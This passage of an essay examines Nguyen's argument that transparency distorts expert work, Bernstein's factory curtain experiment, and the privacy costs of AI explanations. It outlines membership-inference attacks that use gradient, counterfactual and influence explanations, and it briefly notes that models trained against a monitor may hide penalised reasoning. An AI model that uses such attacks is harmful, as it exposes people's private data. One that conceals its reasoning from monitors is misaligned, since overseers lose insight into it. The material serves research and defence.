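In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (not the Timothy Nguyen of earlier sections) thinks O'Neill underestimated the damage transparency does. In her account, experts do what they would have done anyway and invent reasons for the record. Nguyen argues that transparency can also change what they do.

### Reasons that outsiders can't judge

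Nguyen's main target is what he calls public transparency, which means opening expert work to assessment by non-experts. His epistemic intrusion argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the reasons experts act on are not available to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give justifications that non-experts can follow.
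4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and say.

The first step involves making information understandable as well as publishing it. An economist who puts her spreadsheets on a public server has hidden nothing, but most people can't use them to judge her work unless someone translates and simplifies them.

Nguyen defends the second step with two kinds of example. Some expert reasoning is fully explicit but takes training to assess, such as a statistician's judgement that a colleague ran analyses until one looked significant. Other expertise is tacit. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movements and eye contact that the baby is ill, though she may struggle to explain how these signs together indicate illness. If she is allowed to act only on reasons she can explain, she has to rely on simple rules, as a beginner does.

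This argument doesn't assume that the public is stupid, since even a nuclear physicist is a member of the public in medicine, carpentry and art history. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has suggested that a diverse public can pool what its members know. Nguyen replies that the group would still have to recognise a good answer when a member offered it, and that in a vote on climate models, the few climatologists' votes would count no more than anyone else's. Overseers are also short of time. A scientist who becomes a chief executive may be able to evaluate her company's research in principle but have too many other things to oversee.

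The argument depends only on some expertise being hard to explain, which is plausible. That is enough to show that public transparency has a drawback, but how serious it is will differ between fields and has to be judged from evidence about particular cases.

### One arts agency, three distortions

The National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) is the American federal agency that funds the arts. According to the sociologist Jennifer Lena, critics in Congress accused it early on of mishandling money because plays it had funded did badly at the box office. Members of Congress could look up ticket sales, but if the NEA had defended the plays as daring or brilliant, they could not have told a sincere artistic judgement from a favour to a friend.

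Nguyen distinguishes three ways in which experts may respond to such pressure: deception, limitation and guidance. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose an NEA panel can fund one of these plays:

| Play | Panel's view of its merit | Expected ticket sales |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outstanding | $20,000 |
| B | Good | $60,000 |
| C | Weak | $150,000 |

Left alone, the panel would fund play A. In *deception*, it still funds A but tells Congress that it chose the play for its commercial prospects. O'Neill had this case in mind. Deception works only while overseers can't check the story, and box-office receipts are public, so Congress would soon find out.

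In *limitation*, the panel considers only plays that it can defend in public, such as those likely to sell at least $50,000 of tickets. It then uses its own judgement to choose B over C. It gives up its first choice, but its knowledge of theatre still affects the result.

In *guidance*, the panel picks C because it will sell the most tickets. Nguyen distinguishes two forms of guidance. In the first, the panel cares about sales only because its budget depends on them, so it can still give up some money for a better play. In the second, the panel has come to see sales as the point of its work. It then has nothing to weigh against them, and its ability to recognise a good play doesn't affect what it funds.

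Lena's history documents the accusation in Congress, but Nguyen's account of how the NEA might respond is hypothetical. His evidence of guidance at other institutions is stronger. The US Army Corps of Engineers worked for over a century without cost-benefit analysis, weighing values described in words. The historian Theodore Porter found that such analyses became important when Congress began to oversee the Corps directly and members accused it of favouring particular places. The engineers later used them as their main guide. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools after *US News & World Report* began to rank them. Administrators at first weighed their school's rank against other aims, but within a decade most seem to have made it their primary goal.

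Transparency can also be more or less intrusive depending on what outsiders get to see. Nguyen considers it more intrusive to ask a doctor for her reasons for each prescription than to look only at results, such as how many patients she saves, and let her choose her own methods.

### A charity's overhead

Even when experts are judged by results alone, someone has to decide which results count. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, relied for much of its existence on one key measure, overhead. Overhead is the money a charity spends on its own staff, offices and administration, and charities with more of it got worse scores.

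Suppose two charities each receive $100,000 to treat the same disease. One spends $5,000 on overhead, but its deliveries are poorly organised and each treatment costs $10, so it treats 9,500 people. The other spends $20,000 on overhead, including a competent logistics team, which reduces the cost of each treatment to $5. It treats 16,000 people but scores worse on overhead. Nguyen cites experts on charities who say that competition for good scores has pushed organisations to cut staff below what they need.

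He calls a result a litmus test if it reliably identifies real experts and if non-experts can recognise that it does. Bridge-building has one, because anyone can see whether a bridge falls down. Donors mistake a charity's overhead for a litmus test because they don't know how charities work. People who can't tell which experts to trust may also struggle to choose a good measure for judging them.

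In this example, a better measure, such as "people treated per dollar", would rank the charities correctly. Nguyen accepts that the public can judge results in some fields. He also thinks it can reasonably set broad goals for work it pays for, such as a good education. But he objects to the public also setting the exact measure, such as graduation rates or graduates' salaries, in fields where people fully understand the goal only after years of practice. A wrong measure can even make success look like failure. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied US State Department reports that rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its rating would fall.

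### Reasons that only insiders feel

Nguyen's second argument is about reasons that depend on shared experience rather than training. Only members of a community can fully appreciate these *intimate reasons*, because outsiders either don't understand them or don't find them compelling. For example, someone who has spent years listening to hard bop may hear in Thelonious Monk's jagged textures a good reason to give him a grant, but describing the music won't convey that reason to others. If a community has to justify its actions in terms that outsiders accept, its members will have to hide their intimate reasons or stop acting on them.

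Nguyen's main example is a university that set up a support programme for LGBTQ+ students, who faced constant harassment. The university staffed it with members and allies of that community, assuming they would understand what the students needed. The staff wanted to create spaces that only these students could enter. Administrators broadly understood the reasons, but gave more weight to the objection that excluding other students was discriminatory. He thinks they failed to appreciate how strong the reasons were because most of them had never lived with such harassment.

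The case is a useful correction to Bentham, since a majority was watching a vulnerable minority, not citizens watching the powerful. But it is less clear that transparency caused the harm. The administrators had the authority to refuse the request and could have done so without asking for reasons. They may also have been right. People who have suffered harassment know better than others what it is like, but that doesn't settle how to weigh their needs against a rule on equal access.

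### Disclosure or crude numbers?

Most of Nguyen's cases involve a simple number, so the harm may come from the numbers rather than from disclosure. He chose these cases because they show the effect at its harshest, and he says his explanation of why people adopt a score as their goal applies to any metric. The law schools fit this objection well, because a magazine's ranking changed what administrators wanted and could have done so whether or not anyone examined their reasons for particular decisions.

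However, the demand for disclosure helps explain why people use such numbers. Porter argues that quantifying something removes the context strangers would need to understand it, which makes numbers easy to report. An institution that answers to millions of busy people will find them hard to avoid. Better measures can reduce the harm in some fields, but where outsiders struggle to recognise good work, the demand for disclosure is likely to produce another crude number.

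Disclosure can also do harm without any metric, because hostile people can use material shared for legitimate purposes. Opponents of climate and tobacco research have used published scientific data to harass the scientists. When teaching moved online during the COVID pandemic, Nguyen and his colleagues worried that people would circulate clips from recorded lectures out of context.

The philosopher Stephen John makes a different case against transparency in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), focusing mainly on its effect on experts' audience rather than on the experts themselves, who are Nguyen's main concern. Non-experts can't check most scientific claims, so they judge scientists partly by whether they seem to work as scientists should. But many people are mistaken about how scientists should work, so if they see how research really proceeds, they may lose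 trust in claims that deserve it.

One of John's examples is the 2009 release of emails taken from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Informal remarks about how to present data looked like evidence of fraud to many readers. An independent review later upheld the researchers' honesty but criticised them for not being open enough. The case supports John's argument because the emails misled people who didn't know how scientists talk among themselves. But it can also be used to argue for openness, which might have left critics with less to expose if the researchers had practised it earlier. John also has to take into account that people who discover that experts hid something may trust them even less.

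Heather Douglas defends a more limited kind of openness, in which scientists disclose their values so that citizens can rely on scientists whose values resemble their own. A citizen who cares most about avoiding harm to children, for example, might look for a toxicologist with the same priority. Nguyen objects that experts may hold values that outsiders can't easily grasp, and will be tempted to simplify or misstate them if funding or policy is at stake. But he concedes that her proposal avoids some of the problems he describes, because citizens would use the disclosed values to decide whom to trust and wouldn't have to assess each decision.

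### A curtain in a factory

Nguyen relies on histories and fieldwork, which make it hard to isolate the effect of being watched. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) tested that effect experimentally at a mobile phone factory in southern China. The factory had 14,000 employees, and its open floor let managers see every production line.

Bernstein first sent in three Chinese-born students. They worked on the lines for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their colleagues taught them quicker methods and told them not to use these when managers or customers came by. One student estimated that one of these methods let workers attach bar-code labels at least four times as fast as the official method did. Another noticed that the worker who filled in the hourly production board wrote down the target of 240 units without looking at the actual count. In Nguyen's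 terms, the workers responded to observation with both limitation and deception.

For the experiment, Bernstein put a curtain around two randomly chosen lines, an idea that came from a worker. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, which gave him four curtained line-shifts to compare with 28 others over five months. The table shows the average number of defect-free units per hour:

| | Before the curtains | After | Change |
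|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The curtained lines therefore gained 24.9 units relative to the others, or about 11.5% of their earlier output. Bernstein reports a gain of "as much as 10–15 percent". The gain is smaller, at 14.5 to 16.7 units, or 7–8%, in models that also allow for lasting differences between individual lines. His most cautious analysis reduces each line to one average before the curtains and one after. It gives a gain of 21.2 units with a standard error of 9.6, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 40.

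Workers sometimes produce more just because they know someone is studying them. Bernstein tried to rule this out by looking at the night shift, whose workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift. Their output rose even more. But the workers swapped between day and night about once a month, which weakens this check.

The finding supports the distinction between watching results and watching how people achieve them. Managers could still follow the curtained lines' hourly output on their computers, but they couldn't see what the workers did. Workers used this privacy to fix temporary problems and try new ideas, and they no longer wasted time hiding what they did. But they also had fewer visitors to distract them, which could have raised output even if nobody minded being watched. Bernstein never removed the curtains to see whether output would fall again. The watchers were also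 managers in one factory, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what happens when the public watches scientists or arts administrators.

*Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance* (Li and Bernstein, 2022) reports a later experiment in which a service organisation began to show employees the daily figures of everyone in their work group, which only supervisors had seen before. Strictly nonproductive time fell by 11% relative to a control group. The curtain study hid workers' actions from managers but left the output figures visible, so the two results are compatible. The later result counts against any general claim that people work worse when others can see how they are doing, though the effect may depend a good deal on who those others are.

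### Disclosure to fellow experts

If harm comes from overseers who don't understand the work, overseers who do understand it should cause less. The curtained lines fit this idea, because the people inside could see one another's methods and learn from them. Nguyen agrees that disclosure to other experts is the least harmful form of surveillance. For example, a philosophy department might send samples of its students' writing to a philosopher elsewhere, who could judge them without graduation rates or salaries.

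Nguyen thinks that having to satisfy people in the same field can still do harm. Two groups of chemists have different instruments, projects and specialities, so each may misjudge the other. Even two departments with exactly the same expertise would have different histories and ways of talking, so each would find some of the other's reasons hard to understand. This part of the argument is thinly supported, because Nguyen gives no example of a group whose work got worse under such scrutiny. People in the same field can also point out mistakes that the group has missed.

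His other objection is stronger. A legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless won't be reassured when one philosopher approves of another. Specialist regulators raise the same difficulty, since they may come to favour the industry they regulate, especially if they hope to work in it later. The public then has to decide whether to trust the regulators or demand transparency from them too. Expert oversight can protect good work from crude judgements, but it still requires the public to trust some experts.

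### Is "surveillance" the right word?

Nguyen adopts a standard definition of surveillance as close and sustained attention to someone or something for a particular reason. Nobody has to be looking at any given moment. Cameras that recorded everything across London would count even if the police consulted the recordings only after a crime, because someone could look. Information published so that outsiders can assess an institution therefore automatically counts as surveillance. So does information published for another purpose, such as open scientific data, if people are likely to use it to judge its producers.

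The definition is so broad that the paper's title is a milder criticism than it sounds. It even covers a nurse monitoring a patient's heartbeat, because that is close and sustained attention for a reason. Many people associate surveillance with a powerful state spying on individuals, whereas public transparency usually lets individuals look into institutions. Nguyen grants that this reverses the usual direction of power but thinks many of the harms remain. That may be true of a small arts charity, but it is less convincing for a large government department, whose officials have much more power than most of the people who read its reports.

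Nguyen also separates transparency from accountability, by which he means formal procedures for evaluating and punishing failure. He argues that scrutiny can do harm without them. His example is the h-index, a public score for academics. A researcher has an h-index of 3 if three of her articles have at least three citations each, but she doesn't have four with at least four. The score has no official role in some universities, yet Nguyen says that many scholars seem to care about it deeply. He is reporting an observation about his profession, not a measured effect. In several of his other cases, outsiders can impose a penalty without a formal rule. For instance, Charity Navigator can't punish a charity, but donors who read its scores can give elsewhere.

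The word "surveillance" is most helpful for describing what happens when people start to watch themselves. Nguyen draws here on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote about how people internalise an observer's gaze. An official may come to feel that a decision is justified only if she could defend it to an unsympathetic stranger who knows nothing about her work. She will then look for a written policy to cover everything she does, even though nobody has asked her to.

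### When watching is worth the cost

Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency. Trusting experts' intuitions can protect their prejudices as well as their skill. Philosophy departments used to hire people by an intuitive sense of who was good at philosophy, which he says perpetuated the dominance of white men. Merry criticises metrics, but she found that simple numbers were necessary to demonstrate bias in every institution she studied.

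In his view, surveillance is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and those watching them are careful and well-intentioned. It is worst when skilled, decent people have to answer to careless or ignorant ones. It is also easier to justify when the stakes are high, or when experts lack knowledge that others have, as doctors do about what their patients want from treatment. He therefore accepts Bentham's conclusion for political leaders, if power corrupts them as Bentham supposed, but not for every publicly funded body.

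These conditions are sensible but hard to apply. Nguyen says that non-experts struggle to tell corruption from the pursuit of something subtle and valuable. A member of Congress who can't judge plays also can't judge whether the NEA panel is honest, so she doesn't know which of his two situations she is in. For science, he suggests an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. We can see that bridges stay up, so we trust engineers, who trust materials scientists, who trust certain physicists. Each group knows enough about the next group's field to recognise competence in it. This gives the public some grounds for trusting a physicist whose work it can't follow, but it won't help with plays, because no such chain connects experts on plays to a result the public can check.

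Nguyen's more general compromise is to use intrusive transparency only as an occasional check. Outsiders would sometimes inspect the records for serious corruption or bias, then leave the experts to work. That should reduce the pressure to make only decisions that a stranger can approve, but it may not remove it. By Nguyen's own account, people can feel watched by cameras that nobody is looking at. An expert who knows that an inspection could come at any time, and could cover any past decision, has a similar reason to keep a defensible explanation ready for everything she does. Occasional checks would probably work better if experts knew in advance what inspectors would look for, such as undisclosed payments or grants to friends, and could otherwise rely on their own judgement.

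## Who is watched when an AI system is made transparent?

Nguyen's argument concerns experts who have to justify their work to outsiders. Disclosing how an AI system works can also expose people who had no part in building or using it. For example, an explanation of a hospital's model might reveal whose medical records its developers used for training.

### People in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. Learning this alone can harm the person. For example, if all the training records came from an HIV clinic, it reveals the person's diagnosis.

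Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations make such attacks possible. Their simplest attack uses the slopes in a gradient explanation, one for each feature of the input:

1. Submit the person's record and collect the slopes.
2. Calculate their spread, Σ(φᵢ − μ)², where φᵢ is the slope for feature i and μ is the average slope.
3. If the spread is below some threshold, conclude that the record was in the training data.

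Training tends to make a model confident about the records it learns from, and a confident model's output hardly moves when one feature changes slightly. Suppose a model calculates z = 3·x1 − x2 and turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slopes are then 3p(1 − p) and −p(1 − p):

| Record | Output p | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.99 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.0008 |
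| New | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.24 | 0.46 |

To choose a threshold, the attacker can train similar models on her own data, where she knows which records she used.

Half the records in Shokri and colleagues' tests came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on data about shoppers' purchases and Texas hospital stays, but failed on census records, records of diabetic patients and images. The shopping and Texas models had overfitted. They got at least 98% of their training records right, but only 75% and 52% of new ones. The census and diabetes models did about equally well on training records and new ones. Overfitting isn't enough for the attack to work, though. The attack also failed on an image classifier that got 97% of training images right but only 29% of new ones, because the classifier's slopes varied too much from one image to the next.

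Explanations also didn't help an attacker who already had better information. Combining them with the model's predictions and loss worked no better than using the most revealing of the three alone. The extra risk is therefore clearest when a service withholds the model's confidence scores and returns only a label and an explanation.

Some methods explain a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. An attacker can check whether a person's record was in the training data by submitting it and seeing whether the explanation includes it. When Shokri and colleagues had the method show five records, it exposed 63% of the diabetic patients in the training data and 21% of the people in the census data. It exposed every child under 10 in the diabetes data, but these children made up only 0.2% of the records, or about four in each training set of 2,000, so that figure is uncertain.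 Black people in the census data were exposed less often than average, at 16%. Still, unusual records often have more influence on a model, so explanations meant to protect minorities from biased models may expose some of those minorities.

Later attacks have been more successful. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Shokri and colleagues had conjectured that methods such as LIME, which work by altering the input, don't reveal whether an example was in the training data. But Liu and colleagues used LIME, SHAP and five other methods to choose which parts of an image to alter, then recorded how the model's confidence fell. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they recognised 2.2–3.7% of the training images in one test. Out of 10,000 training images and 10,000 others, that would mean 220 to 370 correct identifications and about 10 false ones.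 The attacker would miss most people in such a dataset but could be nearly certain about a few. Liu and colleagues also found that a version without explanations did much better than older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

Counterfactual explanations can also expose training records. The distance from a record to its nearest counterfactual shows how close the record is to the model's decision boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues used this distance to recognise 5.13% of the training records in a set of credit applications, while wrongly flagging 1% of the other records. On several other combinations of data and method, they did little better than guessing.

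If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can read any personal information in it without having to extract it by attacking the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, acknowledges that openness about training data can conflict with privacy. A developer can reduce the conflict by describing its sources and how it handled personal information, without releasing the records. But someone who wants to know whether the developer used her medical file will learn little from such a description.

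### People who receive an explanation

An explanation can also expose the person it is for, even if her record was never in the training data. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every €1,000 of income, and the average income is €40,000. If her report lists income's contribution as −0.10, anyone who sees it and knows those two figures can work out that she earns €30,000.

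Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact recovery is possible in such linear cases. Luo and colleagues attacked more complicated models on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They sent their own inputs to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then estimated other people's private data from those people's reports. Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other features were correlated with it. These attacks require a copy of someone's report, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend storing reports as securely as other sensitive data.

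The best general defence for people in the training data is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can affect the result much. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any set S of possible trained models must satisfy

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in S)

in the strictest version. With ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely. An explanation calculated only from such a model has the same protection. But the noise can make both predictions and explanations worse, and it doesn't protect an applicant whose own report leaks.

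Other defences alter the explanations themselves. *DeepLeak* (2026) reports that, in tests, clipping, masking and adding noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5–95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. An older defence altered only the model's confidence scores, and against it Liu and colleagues' attack still ranked a random training image above a random new one about 87–89% of the time. Withholding explanations may not help either, because an attacker can construct her own from the model's predictions, as LIME does.

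Leakage may also have legal consequences. *Explanations Leak* (2026) argues that leakage makes a model more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR, the same law that entitles people to explanations.

This research shows that transparency can harm people in a way that doesn't depend on Nguyen's argument. Strangers may learn something that a patient in a training set wanted to keep private, even though she isn't under pressure to justify anything.

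### Professionals who overrule a model

Nguyen's argument fits professionals who work with AI much better, although he doesn't discuss them himself. Suppose a hospital requires radiologists to record a reason whenever they reject a model's diagnosis. A radiologist may feel that something is wrong with a scan without being able to say what, like the paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill. She might invent a reason, which would be deception in Nguyen's sense, or overrule the model only when she has a reason that others can check, which would be limitation.

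Whether limitation harms patients depends on how good her unexplained judgements are. Say she disagrees with the model about 100 scans, each of which shows either a tumour or no tumour. She has a checkable reason for 40 of these disagreements and only an overall impression for the other 60. If the rule makes her give in on those 60, the result could be either of these:

| Her impressions are right in | Correct diagnoses lost | Mistakes avoided | Net effect of the rule |
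|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 60 | 36 | 24 | 12 more mistakes |
| 24 of 60 | 24 | 36 | 12 fewer mistakes |

To find out which case it is in, the hospital can let her record "overall impression" as a reason and compare her decisions with later biopsies. This would judge her by results, which Nguyen considers the less intrusive option. It works less well in hiring, where nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have done.

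Requiring doctors to give reasons only when they disagree with the model also makes agreeing easier. This could be dangerous if the model is faulty, since biased predictions already made the clinicians in Jabbour's trial less accurate. But records of overrides could show that a doctor rejects the model's advice more often for some groups of patients than for others. Researchers could test Nguyen's prediction by requiring a random half of the doctors to explain their overrides in writing, then comparing how often each half overrules the model and how often each half is right.

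### Developers and institutions

People who demand transparency from AI developers usually want to influence what the developers do. *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits of transparency, and one of the most important is that transparency can be disconnected from power. An applicant who could read every weight in a lender's model would still need the lender, a regulator or a court to change the decision. CK, the customer refused a phone contract, had to return to court even after winning her case.

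Ananny and Crawford also warn that an organisation can publish so much that the important parts are hard to find. Disclosure can leave individuals to find, interpret and act on the information themselves, which favours people with time and expertise. A developer may also have changed the system by the time anyone finishes studying it. These are good reasons not to rely on disclosure alone, but weaker reasons for secrecy, because an applicant who knows nothing about the decision may not realise she has grounds to complain.

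The political interests that transparency serves can also change. Pozen (2018), in *Transparency's Ideological Drift*, traces such a change in American law. Transparency was mainly a progressive cause in the early twentieth century and again in the 1960s and 1970s, but it is now associated primarily with libertarian or neoliberal aims. Pozen attributes the change partly to declining trust in government, new information technology and corporate capture, but he thinks the most fundamental cause may be diminishing returns. Once public institutions had to follow many rules on openness, further demands did more to threaten their work and legitimacy.

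Disclosure can be used to argue against stronger rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Changing Meaning of Transparency* (2018), many judges in American campaign finance cases such as *Citizens United* treated existing disclosure laws as adequate protection against undue corporate influence. Pozen would instead use transparency to complement regulation, with stronger enforcement and funding.

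His history is about government, but it suggests a problem for AI too. American open-records laws generally apply to public agencies but not private companies. If a city buys a model to detect benefit fraud, a journalist may be able to get officials' emails about it but not the model itself, which the developer can call a trade secret. The public would then see the agency's mistakes in much more detail than the developer's.

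### The model itself

A rule that permits only models with publicly justifiable reasons resembles limitation, because a hospital would choose only among the models it can explain to patients, as Nguyen's arts panel chooses only among the plays it can defend. Suppose an opaque model diagnoses 94% of patients correctly and a readable one 92%. Choosing the readable model would lead to 200 more misdiagnoses per 10,000 patients. Rudin's proposal avoids this loss because it forbids a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

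The parallel is weaker in other respects. The panel's hidden reasons come from years of experience with theatre, whereas the opaque model's extra accuracy might come from a shortcut that fails at another hospital. The panel members can also lose professional judgement, but there is no agreement that a model has privacy or judgement that matters, so the rule most clearly harms patients who get a worse diagnosis because of it. Transparency can still make a model disclose less, because a model trained against a monitor may learn to leave whatever the monitor penalises out of its visible reasoning.

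Some philosophers ask whether people could wrong an AI system by watching it. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Sims point out that many safety measures, including confinement, deception and surveillance, would raise serious ethical questions if we used them on humans. MINT's *AI Welfare* explains that surveillance here refers to interpretability. Reading a model's activations is closer to reading an employee's thoughts than to asking for her reasons, and almost everyone would object if an employer read a person's thoughts without her consent.

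Observing a model could wrong it only if the model has interests that matter morally and observation harms one of them. Being able to suffer wouldn't be enough to show that observation is harmful. A hen can suffer, but a camera in the barn probably doesn't wrong her. People care about privacy partly because they want some control over what others know about them and do with the information, and nobody has established that current models have a comparable interest. Even if a model did, preventing serious harm to people might justify watching it.

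*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, describes the opposite risk, that protecting AI systems from intrusive oversight could make them harder to control. But welfare and safety don't always conflict. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states in language models are relevant to safety, which gives safety researchers a reason to study them even while questions about sentience remain unresolved. Interpretability might be one of the better ways to look for such states, so banning it could also make it harder to discover whether models need protection.

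### Who should see what?

Keeping AI systems secret protects the methods of the organisations that use them, but it doesn't stop surveillance, because those organisations already collect data about people. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale compared this to a one-way mirror, because companies know a great deal about our daily lives while we know little about how they use that knowledge. Dun & Bradstreet had enough data on CK to assess her credit, but she couldn't find out how it had done so.

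The costs described above depend heavily on who receives the information. Pozen argues in *Seeing Transparency More Clearly* that transparency isn't a coherent ideal in itself, and that scholars should study how particular policies work in their context. For an AI system, disclosure could have at least three audiences:

| Audience | What it could receive | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
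| The public | The system's purpose, data sources and error rates for different groups | Debate whether anyone should use it | May judge it by a crude number |
| The person affected | The data about her and what would have changed the result | Correct mistakes, contest the decision, plan | Can't see patterns across other people's cases |
| Qualified auditors | The model, the training data and individual decisions | Test for shortcuts, bias and leaks | Others have to trust them |

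Publishing everything to everyone would create the greatest privacy risk and still wouldn't give most readers an explanation they could use. An applicant needs much less information, but it has to be about her. If she learns that she lost the contract because of a wrong moving date, she can have the date corrected without seeing anyone else's record. But she can't tell whether the model makes the same mistake about thousands of other customers.

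Auditors can examine sensitive records under confidentiality rules and run the model as often as they need to. They should also be less likely than the public to mistake an easily reported figure, such as a charity's overhead, for evidence of good work. But they may come to favour the companies they inspect, especially if those companies pay them. Publishing their methods and overall findings would provide some check on this without exposing the records. Auditors also face the problem Ananny and Crawford describe, since finding that a model is biased doesn't help the people it harms if the auditor can't make anyone fix it.
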